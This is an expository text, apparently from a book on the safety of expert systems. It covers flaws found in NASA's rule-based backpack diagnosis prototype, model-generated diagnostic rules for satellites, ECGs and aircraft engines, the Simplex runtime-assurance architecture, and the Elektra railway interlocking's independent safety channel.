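When there is no command, every thruster should be off. If one is open, the pilot accelerates without having asked to, one of the faults a pilot would most want to know about. In this situation the prototype enters an endless loop and never reports the fault.

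When given several commands at once, the prototype makes the opposite mistake and answers without testing anything. Its developers assumed that commands would come one at a time, but no rule checks this. A pilot who rotates while moving forward gives two commands at once, which the real control units can handle. None of the prototype's testing rules match, so it records no failure and reports that the backpack is operating correctly.

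In one test case logged in the study, the pilot's controls command a pitch rotation and a downward movement at the same time. Attitude hold is on, but the gyroscopes it relies on are off. Only one of the two downward thrusters on side A is open. The program fires five rules, prints that sides A and B are on, and reports that the test case is complete.

The remaining two classes involve a less serious error. If the suspect unit passes its backup test, the program reports a "coupled" failure before testing the second unit, though that message fits only when both units work properly on their own. The program then tests the second unit and recovers correctly, but in the meantime the pilot has a false report.

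The treatment of multiple commands also illustrates how requirements written after a program can repeat its mistakes. The prototype had no explicit specification, so Rushby and Crow reconstructed one, largely from the code. Their version includes an instruction to declare a control unit sound, without examining its outputs, whenever more than one command is present. The prototype follows this instruction, so the mistake is apparent only from the general requirement to detect faults, which they wrote independently of the code.

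### How the order of the rules blocked the proof

Since the prototype follows a fixed procedure, Rushby and Crow hoped to prove that it always carries out the steps in the right sequence. They planned to use the same approach as in the grocery example, where an invariant held whichever rule the engine fired. Here they needed a transition property, which is a condition on each step and not on each state. If $W$ is the content of working memory before a step and $W'$ its content afterwards, they had to show that

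$$T(W, W') \text{ holds for every rule that could fire in } W.$$

For the backpack, $T$ would require, among other things, that the program never move from "testing unit A" to "unit A is good" unless A has passed its test.

The attempt failed because the program's behaviour did not agree with its rules. Suppose that unit A is faulty in both modes. After the failure in primary mode, a rule switches off unit B so that A can be tested alone. Two rules then match at once. A testing rule matches because the wrong thrusters are open, and it would record that A has failed again. A recovery rule matches because no failure is on record yet, and it would mark A as good. If the testing rule fires first, the recovery rule no longer matches, but if the recovery rule fires first, A passes without a test.

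CLIPS gives precedence to rules with a higher "salience", a priority number that the programmer can assign, and to rules that newer facts have enabled. Neither criterion determines whether the testing rule or the recovery rule fires first, because they have the same salience and the same fact enables both. According to the CLIPS documentation, the order is then not guaranteed. In practice, the version that Rushby and Crow used fired the rule that came earlier in the file, and the developers had put the testing rules first. When Rushby and Crow moved the recovery rules to the front, the program marked unit A as suspect, never tested it, and declared it good.

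The proof could not succeed because the rules alone did not guarantee the property. It held only for those rules, in that order, on that version of CLIPS. A more detailed proof could have included the engine's choices, but it would have had to model the core of CLIPS, including the history of earlier rule firings. It would also not have applied to a later version that made those choices differently.

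Ordinary testing could not reveal the dependence either, because in every test the rules fired in the order that made the program work. Rushby and Crow noticed it only when they could not explain from the rules why the program worked. They recommended a test mode for CLIPS that would put such rules in random order. If each of the two rules had an even chance of firing first, ten runs with a faulty unit A would miss the error with a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%.

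The developers could have removed the dependence by giving the testing rules a higher salience, in line with the documentation. But the program already used eight levels of salience, enough to trigger a warning from a CLIPS checking tool. Recording each pass explicitly would be a more robust repair. One rule would add the fact "unit A has passed" when the correct thrusters are open, and the recovery rule would require that fact. The program could then not skip the test, whatever order the rules fired in, and the transition property would be provable without knowledge of conflict resolution.

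### What automatic checkers look for

In this period, several groups were developing tools to find errors in rule bases without running them. Consistency checkers look for rules that conflict or duplicate one another, and completeness checkers look for cases that no rule covers. In *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues describe plans for Lockheed's EVA toolset to do both kinds of checking for rules written in any expert-system language.

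A consistency checker cannot simply ask whether the rules contradict one another in logic. Consider this pair:

- If $p$, then $q$.
- If $p$ and $r$, then not $q$.

The two rules are logically consistent, and together they imply that $p$ and $r$ are never both true. But if $p$ and $r$ are both in working memory, both rules match, and the system can conclude both $q$ and not $q$. A checker has to look for rules whose conclusions conflict and whose conditions can hold together. Usually only an expert in the field can say whether $p$ and $r$ can occur together. The second rule may even be a deliberate exception to the first, in which case the developer has to make sure it takes priority.

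The backpack's ordering error has this form. Let $p$ mean that unit A is on alone in backup mode with no failure on record, $q$ that A is good, and $r$ that the wrong thrusters are open. The recovery rule concludes $q$ from $p$, while the testing rule concludes the opposite from $p$ and $r$. However, the developers represented "good" and "failed" as two unrelated facts rather than as a fact and its negation, so a checker would find no conflict unless someone specified that the two exclude each other.

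Another approach is to test whether the order of firing can change the final result. Rushby and Crow examined a standard method from the theory of term rewriting, which studies systems that repeatedly replace one expression with another. They showed why it fails on rules like those of CLIPS with a small example, in which each rule replaces the fact on the left with the one on the right:

- A becomes B.
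- A becomes C.
- B becomes D.
- C becomes D, unless E is present.

The standard method looks for rules that compete for the same fact. Only the two rules for A compete, and the routes through B and C both lead to D, so the rules pass. But if working memory starts with A and E, the route through B ends with D and E, while the route through C stops at C and E. The method misses this because the difference depends on E, which neither of the competing rules mentions.

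The backpack program became a shared test case for such tools. *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes applying EVA to it. Christopher Landauer of The Aerospace Corporation analysed it by hand in a paper in NASA's *First CLIPS Conference Proceedings* (1990). He treated the rules as a mathematical object and looked for conflicts, gaps, redundancy, isolated rules and uneven patterns. For example, if two variables almost always appear together in the rules, a rule with only one of them is worth checking. He found several errors and could easily fix some of them, but he could not correct others without a geometric model of the thruster positions. Since different methods tended to find different errors, he recommended using several on any critical rule base.

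Rushby and Crow used CLIPS's checking tool, text searches and a close reading of the rules. They found two rules with the same name, four facts that the program recorded but never used, and a rule that recorded "checking thruster" where other rules required "checking thrusters". CLIPS accepts any fact a programmer writes, so a misspelling creates a new fact. They also found four gyroscope rules that required attitude hold to be off, while all the others required it to be on. Landauer's method is meant to find this kind of uneven pattern, which matters because a rule that fails to match counts as a pass.

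### Which safeguards would have caught the errors

The prototype could have had three inexpensive external safeguards without any change to its rules: a time limit on its answers, a check on its inputs, and an independent lookup table of correct thruster settings.

| Error in the prototype | Time limit | Input check | Independent table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loop when there is no command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
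| No test when there are several commands | No | Yes | Only if it covers combinations |
| Faulty unit passes after reordering of the rules | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong condition in four gyroscope rules | No | No | Yes |
| "Coupled" failure reported too early | No | No | No |

The time limit detects only the endless loop, since the program returns an answer promptly in every other case. The limit also does not identify the fault. When it expires, the pilot knows that there is no diagnosis and can go back to the manual procedure, but the stuck thruster is still open.

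The input check would verify that there is exactly one command and that the settings are consistent with each other. If either condition fails, the program should report "not tested", which prevents a false assurance but does not find the fault. This result could be common, because pilots have good reason to move and rotate at the same time. When there is no command, the program can still test for faults, because every thruster should be off.

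The lookup table catches most of the errors, provided it runs separately without waiting for the rules to finish. Whenever the program reports a unit as good, the table check examines the open thrusters and overrides the report if they are wrong. To cover simultaneous commands, the table would have to include the real unit's instructions for combining them, which the prototype's developers left out. Neither the table nor the rules would catch an error in NASA's documentation, because both would contain it. The table also cannot catch the premature "coupled" message, because no readings from the second unit's backup test are available at that point. Preventing that message requires a procedural check that withholds it until both units have passed.

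This table would do nearly everything the prototype was built to do, so it would make more sense to keep the table and discard the rules. In load planning, the checker is useful because checking a plan is much easier than finding one, but for the backpack, checking is the task itself. Of the 104 rules, 73 already form an awkwardly written lookup table.

### 1,500 lines of CLIPS against 100 of BASIC

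Rushby and Crow rewrote the control-unit diagnosis in BASIC, a simple conventional programming language, in about 100 lines. The same part of the CLIPS program took nearly 1,500. Much of the difference arose because CLIPS had no procedures that a programmer could reuse with different values, so the developers had to write dozens of nearly identical rules, one for each combination of command and mode. The BASIC version also makes its assumptions explicit and prints an error message if it receives several commands. It was only a proof of concept that omitted the tank tests, and Rushby and Crow had not tested it on every input.

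Rushby and Crow concluded that languages like CLIPS were unsuitable for detecting and recovering from faults in critical equipment. Advocates of these languages often said that programmers could understand the rules without thinking about how the engine would execute them, which Rushby and Crow called "a dangerous, but widespread, delusion". They recommended that NASA re-examine any rule-based program it meant to use in a critical application and consider rewriting it as a conventional program.

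This broad conclusion rests on a single program, and Rushby and Crow acknowledged its limits. The prototype was only a demonstration, had not been exhaustively tested before they received it, and modelled a much simpler device than the real backpack. Most importantly, its task was procedural. It carried out a fixed sequence of tests and did not search for a solution by rules of thumb, so Rushby and Crow did not consider it AI software "in any meaningful sense". It was a poor trial of minimum competency requirements because its behaviour could be specified completely, and Rushby had devised those requirements for programs whose full behaviour nobody could specify. The study is better evidence for a narrower claim, that rules are a risky way to write a procedure because the sequence of steps then depends on how the engine selects rules.

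NASA later taught minimum competency requirements to some of its developers. French, Culbert and Hamilton included them among ten techniques in a one-day course for flight controllers and programmers, described in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*. Their survey of expert-system projects in government and industry had found that fewer than half had any documented requirements. They also planned to assess prototypes for the Space Station Freedom control centre against minimum requirements for safety, service and competency. They never assessed any this way, mainly because the station's design had changed so much by the time the prototypes were ready for evaluation.

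## Fault diagnosis in satellites and aircraft: models and fallbacks beneath the rules

A checker can block a bad answer, but it does not supply a better one. That is a serious limitation in fault diagnosis, because the crew of a failing aircraft needs some idea of what is wrong. Engineers have tried to improve the worst answers in two ways. One is to generate the rules from a model of the machine, which leaves fewer gaps than writing them by hand. The other is to keep the experts' rules and add a simpler method for cases the rules do not cover.

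### Two diagnosers for a satellite's power supply

In *The Induction of Fault Diagnosis Systems from Qualitative Models*, Pearce (1988) generated rules for diagnosing faults in a satellite's electrical power system. A hand-coded expert system for the same task already existed. Pearce instead built a qualitative model, which describes a device in terms such as "high", "low" and "absent" rather than in exact numbers. A computer used the model to simulate the failure of every component, and a learning algorithm turned the results into diagnostic rules.

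An invented circuit is enough to show how this works. A solar panel feeds a heater through a switch, and sensors report the voltage at the panel, the voltage where the current leaves the switch, and the current through the heater. The model predicts these readings when the heater should be on:

| Failed component | Voltage at panel | Voltage after switch | Heater current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | No | No | No |
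| Switch (stuck open) | Yes | No | No |
| Heater | Yes | Yes | No |

The learning algorithm looks for the fewest conditions that separate the rows. Zero voltage at the panel is enough to identify a panel failure. Identifying a switch failure requires two conditions, voltage at the panel and none after the switch. Nobody has to remember to write a rule for the heater, because the simulation has already produced the example.

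Rushby reported how Pearce's two systems compared. KIC, a rule-base checker like those engineers tried on the backpack program, examined both sets of rules, and a satellite simulator supplied the test faults.

| | Handwritten rules | Generated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 110 | 75 |
| Problems found by KIC | 7 | 0 |
| Simulated faults diagnosed correctly | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Development time | Full | Half as long |

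Rushby compared the generated rules to compiled code, the machine instructions a computer produces from a program people can read. Programmers look for mistakes in the readable program, and engineers could similarly concentrate on the satellite model, which is easier to understand than 75 separate rules. He considered the approach very promising. He thought rule-base checkers dealt with the symptoms of unreliable rules rather than the cause.

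Fourteen faults are too few to establish how much better the generated rules were. Assuming both systems faced the same faults, they differed on four, and the generated rules were right each time. If each system were equally likely to be right when they differed, this would happen with a probability of $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%. As with MYCIN's ten cases, even a perfect score doesn't rule out a high error rate. A system that misdiagnosed 19% of faults would still have about a 5% chance of getting 14 random ones right. The saving in development time is also hard to interpret, because Pearce may have learned something from the existing system.

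### What "complete" means

Pearce's stronger claim does not depend on the 14 tests. The generated rules are complete and consistent with the model, and they diagnose every component failure in the model correctly. If $D$ is the set of failures in the model, $M(d)$ the symptoms that the model predicts for failure $d$, and $G$ the generated rules, then

$$d \in G(M(d)) \quad \text{for every } d \in D.$$

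If the rules receive the symptoms that the model predicts for any failure in $D$, their answers include that failure. This guarantee applies to the satellite only if the actual failure is in $D$ and produces the predicted symptoms.

Suppose the model of the invented circuit leaves out the wire between the switch and the heater. If the wire breaks, there is voltage at the panel and after the switch but no current through the heater. The rules then wrongly diagnose a failed heater, even though they are complete with respect to the model.

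Combinations of failures cause a similar problem. If the panel and the heater both fail, the readings are the same as when only the panel fails. Rules generated from individual failures identify only the panel failure, and the ground controllers discover the heater fault when they restore power.

Pearce recognised that validation then means ensuring that the simulation behaves like the real device. This is still an improvement, because an engineer who notices the missing wire can add it to the model and generate a new set of rules without working out which of the old rules it affects.

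### KARDIO and combinations of heart disorders

KARDIO, an expert system for interpreting electrocardiograms (ECGs), used the same method on a problem where the main difficulty was combinations of disorders. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and its shape changes with arrhythmias, which are disturbances of the heart's rhythm. Mozetič and Pfahringer (1992), in *Improving Diagnostic Efficiency in KARDIO*, give two reasons why the developers did not write the diagnostic rules directly. The medical literature did not systematically describe the ECGs that complicated combinations of disorders produce, and no simple rule predicts these ECGs from those of the separate disorders.

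The developers therefore modelled the heart as an electrical network. Some components generate impulses, others conduct or combine them, and others translate the result into features of the ECG. The model defines each arrhythmia by the values of seven variables, such as the state of the heart's natural pacemaker. The variables allow 52,920 combinations. The developers excluded those that were physiologically impossible or medically uninteresting, and the version that Mozetič and Pfahringer describe covers 943 arrhythmias, which arise from 29 single disorders. A program simulated every arrhythmia, stored the resulting ECG descriptions in a table, and compressed the table into if-then rules.

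KARDIO could in principle have used the model itself for diagnosis, but the model runs efficiently only from disorder to ECG. To work from ECG to disorder, the program has to find which pairs of impulses could have combined to produce each observed impulse, and most of the pairs it tries are impossible. A simple search took more than a second per ECG on average. The generated rules avoid repeating this search for every patient.

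KARDIO lists every arrhythmia in its model that could have caused the ECG, because different arrhythmias can produce the same ECG. In one of Mozetič and Pfahringer's examples, the patient has a fast rhythm from the upper chambers of the heart and extra beats from the junction between the upper and lower chambers. The ECG can be the same whether or not the patient also has LGL syndrome, a conduction disorder, so the system returns both possibilities. A doctor needs other evidence to choose between them.

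*An Experiment in Automatic Synthesis of Expert Knowledge through Qualitative Modelling*, by Mozetič, Bratko and Lavrač, reports that cardiologists verified the knowledge the model generated. The book *Kardio*, by Bratko and his colleagues, cites cardiologists' estimate that the system performed as well as an internal medicine specialist highly skilled at reading ECGs. That estimate is an expert opinion about overall skill and does not limit how serious the system's worst error could be. Cardiologists also did not unanimously agree that the model of the heart was correct.

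KARDIO shows that the method can cover far more combinations than an expert could write down, but its guarantee excludes patients whose hearts are in states that someone judged medically uninteresting. Its input is a description of the ECG rather than the electrical signal, so if the description contains a mistake, the rules diagnose the wrong ECG.

### Faultfinder: a less detailed diagnosis

An aircraft engine can fail in too many ways for engineers to simulate each one. When a turbine blade breaks off, for example, the effects depend on how many other blades it damages and where the pieces go. Abbott (1991), in *Robust Fault Diagnosis of Physical Systems in Operation*, considered it futile to describe every possible failure in detail, because nobody could guarantee the list was complete. She proposed that a diagnostic system fall back on less detailed knowledge when its detailed knowledge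 did not fit the case.

NASA's Langley Research Center applied this idea in Faultfinder, an expert system intended to help flight crews detect faults, diagnose them and plan a recovery. *An evaluation of a real-time fault diagnosis expert system for aircraft applications* (Schutte, Abbott and colleagues, 1987) describes a version that monitored the engines and hydraulics of a generic aircraft. *Robust Operative Diagnosis as Problem Solving in a Hypothesis Space* (Abbott, 1988) describes the diagnostic work in more detail, under the program name Draphys.

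A monitor compares sensor readings with the values that a numerical simulation predicts for a healthy engine. It reports differences such as "fuel flow is high", even if the reading is within the engine's normal operating range. Draphys then compares these differences with its stored rules, which associate particular sequences of symptoms with known faults. Abbott based these rules on interviews with pilots and engine designers and on records of actual faults.

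If the rules do not produce a suitable diagnosis, Draphys reasons from a model of how the components depend on one another. At this level it records only that a reading is abnormal, not whether it is high or low. For each component that might be at fault, it simulates how the fault would spread and keeps the component as a candidate if the result accounts for all the current symptoms.

In Abbott's example, the first abnormal reading is N1, the speed of the engine's fan. Either a faulty fan or a faulty N1 sensor could explain it. Shortly afterwards, N2, the speed of the high-pressure compressor, also becomes abnormal. A faulty N1 sensor cannot affect the compressor, but a faulty fan can, because it supplies the compressor with air. Draphys therefore rules out the sensor fault and identifies the fan as the source, without determining what has happened to the fan.

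Draphys also has a model of which components are physically close together. A broken fan blade can cut a hydraulic line in the wing, even though the fan and the hydraulics have no working connection. The program can combine the two models, first simulating the physical damage and then its effects on both systems.

### What a less detailed diagnosis gives the crew

The pilots whom Abbott interviewed had default actions for faults they could not identify precisely. A pilot who knew only that the compressor had failed would shut down the engine, but one who knew that a compressor blade had eroded might just reduce the throttle. Pilots would also shut down the engine for an unexplained fan failure, but if the cause was ice, they would turn on the de-icing system.

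A less detailed diagnosis is therefore useful when one action is acceptable for every fault it might refer to. Abbott compares this to a doctor who knows that a patient has a bacterial infection but cannot identify the bacteria, and prescribes an antibiotic that works against many kinds. The treating physicians in the MYCIN study did much the same, and their patients received more drugs than they needed. The equivalent harm in an aircraft is losing an engine that de-icing might have saved.

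The default action is harder to choose when the candidates are different components. While the fault could be in either the fan or its sensor, shutting down the engine would be right only if the fan had failed. Draphys could not rank its candidates by likelihood because it could not represent uncertainty. In this example the next symptom shows which component failed, but the crew may have to act before it appears.

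### The eight accident cases

Abbott evaluated Draphys on eight real engine-related airliner accidents. Paul Schutte, a NASA colleague who also worked on Faultfinder, reconstructed the symptoms, and the program diagnosed each case twice, once with the stored rules and once with the model. The model had about 40 components and 100 connections. Abbott counted a diagnosis as successful if the correct explanation was among the candidates, because even a human expert may not be able to narrow the list further from the same readings.

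The model diagnosed seven accidents, and the rules diagnosed two of those seven. The rules therefore made the answers more specific but did not increase the number of accidents that the program could diagnose. The other five, which the rules missed, involved physical damage that spread from one component to another.

However, the success criterion was generous. In four of the seven successes, the model narrowed the fault to one candidate, and in another it narrowed it to two. In the other two successes, it listed every main part of the engine (the fan, compressor, combustor and turbine), which would tell a pilot little more than that something in the engine is wrong.

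Four of the eight accidents had also guided the program's design. The model missed only one of the eight, so it must have diagnosed at least three of the four that Abbott had set aside for evaluation, which is encouraging but very limited evidence. Because every case was a real failure, the test could not measure how often Draphys would report a fault in a healthy engine, an error that Rushby and Crow's minimum requirements prohibit.

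The model missed the accident in which an engine failed in a heavy rainstorm after taking in a massive amount of water. It could represent only faults that began in a component, so it wrongly listed the combustor and the turbine as possible sources. As with Pearce's satellite, the model could not identify a cause it did not contain. The fallback extended the program's coverage but did not set a minimum level of competence for every possible case.

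The results also show a problem with when the fallback starts. In at least five of the eight cases, the rules gave a specific but wrong diagnosis, usually a broken turbine blade, rather than no diagnosis. This did no harm in the evaluation because Abbott ran the model on every case. In normal operation, Draphys runs the model only when the rules have not produced a suitable diagnosis. If it accepted a wrong diagnosis as suitable, the crew would receive that diagnosis and the better method would never run.

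### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed in the 1990s, gives control engineers a precise way to decide when a fallback should take over. Sha explained the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally operates the machine. It may perform very well, but nobody has proved it safe. The fallback is a simple controller that engineers have verified can keep the machine safe from a known range of starting conditions, though it performs less well. Switching logic decides which of the two is in control.

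At regular intervals, the system does the following:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The switching logic predicts where the command could take the machine by the next interval, allowing for disturbances such as wind.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from every predicted state, the switching logic carries out the command.
4. Otherwise it rejects the command, and the simple controller takes over.

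The important idea is to switch before the machine becomes unsafe, while recovery is still possible. Let $S$ be the set of safe states, $k(x)$ the simple controller's command in state $x$, and $N(x,u,w)$ the next state after command $u$ and disturbance $w$. A set of states $R$ is recoverable if every state in $R$ is also in $S$, and

$$N(x, k(x), w) \in R \quad \text{for every } x \in R \text{ and every expected } w.$$

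The simple controller can therefore keep the machine in $R$ indefinitely once it is there. The switching logic accepts the complex controller's command $u$ only if

$$N(x, u, w) \in R \quad \text{for every expected } w.$$

The proof of safety is an induction, like Rushby's proof for the grocery bags. The machine starts in $R$. At each step, either the switching logic accepts a command that keeps it in $R$, or the simple controller keeps it there. Since every state in $R$ is safe, the machine is safe at every step. Engineers also have to show that nothing unsafe happens between steps. The proof holds whatever commands the complex controller sends, even random ones.

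### A numerical example

Suppose a drone is descending, and the simple controller can slow it by 2 metres per second every second until it hovers. A drone descending at $v$ metres per second needs $v^2/4$ metres to stop. If its height is $h$ metres, it is recoverable as long as

$$\frac{v^2}{4} \le h.$$

The drone is at 30 metres and descending at 8 metres per second. Its complex controller has a fault and keeps issuing commands that would speed up the descent by 2 metres per second every second. The switching logic checks a command every half second.

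| State | Height (m) | Descent speed (m/s) | Height needed to stop (m) | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30.00 | 8 | 16.00 | Yes |
| After the first command | 25.75 | 9 | 20.25 | Yes |
| After a second such command | 21.00 | 10 | 25.00 | No |

The switching logic allows the first command and rejects the second before anything has gone wrong. The simple controller then takes over at 25.75 metres and brings the drone to a hover 5.5 metres above the ground.

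An alarm at a fixed height would not give the same protection. If the simple controller took over only at 10 metres, the drone would already be descending at 12 metres per second and would need 36 metres to stop. It would hit the ground at about 10 metres per second even if the simple controller worked perfectly.

The guarantee depends on the simple controller performing as its designers assumed. If a weak battery reduced the braking to 1.2 metres per second squared, a drone that began to brake at a height of 25.75 metres would need 33.75 metres to stop, and would hit the ground at about 4.4 metres per second. Designers can allow for a weak battery by requiring more height, but the simple controller then takes over more often when there is no danger. They must also decide when to return control to the complex controller. Without a margin, the two could alternate every half second.

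### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance because it enforces safety while the system runs, rather than relying only on earlier tests. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose flight-control system had a sophisticated primary controller and a backup based on the proven control laws of the older 747.

ASTM International published F3269, a standard for runtime assurance, in 2017. It originally applied to unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. The standard describes a complex function, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Engineers can concentrate the most demanding verification on the monitor, switch and recovery functions, which is useful if the complex function contains machine learning and can't be verified by the usual methods. A manufacturer still has to persuade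 the aviation authority that the recovery functions work in all the conditions the aircraft will fly in.

Some fighter aircraft apply the same principle to a human pilot. The US Air Force has used an automatic system for avoiding collisions with the ground on its F-16s since 2014. It continually compares the path of a possible recovery manoeuvre with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance to clear the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb. This protects a pilot who has lost consciousness, for example. A conscious pilot can override the system.

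Airliners have more often relied on the pilot as the fallback. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) explains that safety assurance in aviation relied on automated functions handing authority to a human. The pilot then acts as the simple controller, although nobody can prove from which states a surprised pilot will recover. The paper studies flights with fewer crew members, where automation would have to provide more of the recovery.

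An aircraft in flight needs a recovery function to replace any unsafe command that the monitor rejects, whereas on a railway, blocking the command may be enough.

### Why diagnosis is harder to protect

The switching logic in a Simplex system can test a command because it receives the drone's height and speed from sensors and can predict the command's effect using the laws of motion. Whether the drone can stop in time depends only on its height, its speed and the strength of its brakes.

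No sensor measures how far a diagnosis is from the truth. If Draphys reports a fan failure, the danger depends on whether the fan has really failed, which is what the crew wants the program to find out. The danger also depends on what the pilot does next, since a wrong diagnosis causes no harm if the pilot ignores it but can cause a crash if it leads the pilot to shut down the only working engine.

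A designer could still improve the trigger for the fallback by testing whether a diagnosis accounts for the symptoms. Suppose the rules point to a broken turbine blade but the model leaves only the fan as a candidate. The program could detect the conflict and withhold the rules' more specific answer. However, this test rejects only diagnoses that conflict with the evidence. When the model lists all four main parts of the engine as candidates, a wrong diagnosis of any of them passes.

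It is more practical to apply the recoverability condition to the action based on the diagnosis. On an aircraft with two engines, the system could recommend shutting one down only if the other can keep the aircraft flying. The system can check this from the second engine's readings and the aircraft's weight and height, without knowing what is wrong with the first. If the diagnosis is mistaken, the crew loses a healthy engine but can still land.

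The condition is less helpful when both engines have symptoms, because it then rules out shutting down either one. The system could recommend reducing the throttle, which the pilot can easily reverse, and waiting for more evidence. But a failing engine may continue to damage the aircraft during that wait, whereas the drone can hover while someone works out what went wrong. Abbott warned that critical damage can occur while a crew waits for all the symptoms to appear.

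## The Elektra railway interlocking: a second channel that can block commands

A stopped train is nearly always safe, so a railway can keep its signals red when there is doubt. Austrian engineers relied on this when they designed Elektra, a computer system for controlling signals and points that they began developing in 1985. One part of Elektra works out commands, and a separately designed part can block them. The blocking part began as a rule-based system whose rules, unlike those of MYCIN or AALPS, only checked another program's answers.

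### What an interlocking prevents

A railway interlocking connects signals and points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, so that nobody can set a dangerous combination of them. Bellini, Nesi and Zaza describe it as an arrangement of signalling devices that prevents conflicting train movements by displaying a stop signal unless the route is clear and safe. When a signaller asks for a route, the interlocking grants it only if the points are set for that route and locked, the track is empty, and no other train has permission to use it.

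Engineers can make the electronics fail in the safe direction too. In an interlocking recorded by the European Patent Office, the computer has to keep sending an alternating signal to hold a device in a potentially unsafe setting, such as a green light. A steady signal gives the safe setting. If a circuit fails with its output stuck on or off, the signal is steady, so the light shows red.

Stopping trains does not always keep them safe. A train travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 550 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time for a signal that turns red 200 metres ahead. A burning train should usually leave a tunnel before it stops. If a fault keeps signals red for hours, staff may start to authorise movements by hand, without the interlocking's protection. An interlocking that stops trains too often can therefore create danger, even if each stop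 is safe.

### Different channels and triplicated hardware

*The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes how Alcatel Austria designed Elektra for safety and availability. Elektra has two channels of different design to meet the safety requirements, and triplicated hardware to keep the system available. On-line recovery brings a failed computer back into service while the others keep running.

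The two measures protect against different faults. If three computers run the same program and the majority decides, the trains keep running when one processor breaks, because the other two outvote it. But a mistake in the program affects all three computers in the same way, so voting doesn't catch it. The second channel runs a different program, which may not contain that mistake and so may block the wrong command.

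| Fault | Three copies of one program | Two different channels, one computer each |
|---|---|---|
| A processor breaks | The other two outvote it | Trains stop |
| The route program contains a mistake | All three give the same wrong command | The other channel can block the command |
| The station plan is wrong | No protection | No protection if both channels use the plan |

Two channels without spare hardware would stop the trains often, because a command needs both of them. Suppose each computer is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others. With one computer per channel, both channels work $0.99^2 = 98\%$ of the time, and the station is closed for about seven days a year. If each channel has three computers and needs any two, it works for a fraction

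$$3(0.99)^2(0.01) + (0.99)^3 \approx 0.9997$$

of the time. Both channels then work about 99.94% of the time, and the station is closed for about five hours a year. The extra computers do nothing to correct a mistake in either program.

Engineers call this kind of blocking channel a safety bag. Part 7 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 (IEC 2000) defines it as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification. Its only purpose is to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions".

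A safety bag is written from a separate specification, unlike what IEC calls diverse programming, in which several teams each write a program from one specification and the system compares the results. If that one specification omits the rule that two trains must not approach the same platform from opposite ends, every team may leave out the check, and the programs' results will match. A safety bag's developers start from a list of dangers, so they have a separate chance to think of the head-on collision. They may still overlook it, and separate development does not guarantee that two channels will fail independently.

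### A route request, allowed and refused

Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, describe the prototype of Elektra's safety module. The prototype was a production system (another name for a rule-based system), which they were building in the AI language OPS83 with about 100 to 200 safety assertions written as rules.

A much smaller invented example shows how such a channel can work. A single track reaches a station from the west, divides to serve platforms 1 and 2, and becomes a single track again to the east. There are points at each end. Signal W controls entry from the west and signal E controls entry from the east. The safety channel has four rules:

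1. Block any movement of points that are locked or have a train on them.
2. Block a green signal unless all the points on its route are locked in the right position.
3. Block a green signal unless all the track on its route is empty.
4. Block a green signal if another active route uses any of the same track.

The signaller asks to bring a train from the west into platform 2. The main channel looks up what the route requires and proposes the commands one at a time. While the train is still approaching, the signaller mistakenly asks to bring another train from the east into the same platform. The main channel should reject this request, but its programmers forgot to make it check whether another train already has permission to enter, so it only checks that the platform is empty.

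| Proposed command | Safety channel's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the west points to platform 2 and lock them | The points are free and unlocked | Allowed |
| Set signal W to green | Points locked, track empty, no other route active | Allowed |
| Turn the east points to platform 2 and lock them | The points are free and unlocked | Allowed |
| Set signal E to green | The route from the west uses the same platform | Blocked by rule 4 |

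Rule 3 would not have prevented the collision, because platform 2 is still empty when the main channel makes its last proposal. Signal E stays red, the first train arrives normally, and the second waits outside the station.

The safety channel doesn't propose an alternative for the second train. The signaller can request platform 1, which is free, and the main channel can then release the east points and set them for the new route. If the main channel keeps proposing the blocked command, as the grocery program could with its last jar, the train waits until a person intervenes, so the railway needs a fallback to keep trains moving, though not to keep them apart.

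The safety channel also allows commands that are safe but wrong. If the signaller requests a route to platform 2 and the main channel sets a clear route to platform 1, all four rules hold. The passengers on platform 2 miss their train, even though the safety channel has worked as designed.

### A missing rule

The four rules allow an accident because none of them restricts unlocking. After signal W has turned green, a faulty main channel could unlock the west points, and rule 1 would then let it move them in front of the approaching train.

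Rushby's inductive method would expose the gap. The invariant would be that whenever a signal is green, all the points on its route are locked in the right position. Rule 2 ensures this when the signal turns green. The developer then has to ask which commands could later make the invariant false, and "unlock the points" is one of them.

A rule that forbids unlocking the points while the signal is green restores the invariant, but the train is still not safe. The main channel could turn the signal red, then unlock the points and move them while the train is 200 metres away and unable to stop. The fifth rule therefore has to block unlocking until the train has passed over the points or, if the signal has returned to red, until any approaching train has stopped.

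Testing commands is also not enough, because danger can arise without one. If a loose wagon rolls into platform 2 after signal W has turned green, there is no command for the safety channel to reject. IEC's definition covers this case by requiring a safety bag to monitor the main computer continuously. If it detects a move towards a hazardous state, either it or the main computer must return the system to a safe one. Here, that would mean turning signal W red, which protects the train only if there is still room to brake. The Simplex architecture deals with the same problem by acting while recovery is still possible.

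### Why the rules belong in the checker

The backpack program worked only because its rules were in a helpful order, which is a good reason to distrust a safety channel written as if-then rules. A blocking channel can avoid this weakness if each of its rules can only block commands.

Let $s$ be the state of the station, $u$ the proposed command, and $B_i(s)$ the set of commands that rule $i$ accepts. The channel allows $u$ only if

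$$u \in B_1(s) \cap B_2(s) \cap \dots \cap B_n(s).$$

The order of the rules makes no difference to an intersection. One rule is enough to block the command, whether the engine reaches it first or last, so the engine needs no conflict resolution. If two rules disagree, the stricter one applies, so a contradiction between them is not dangerous.

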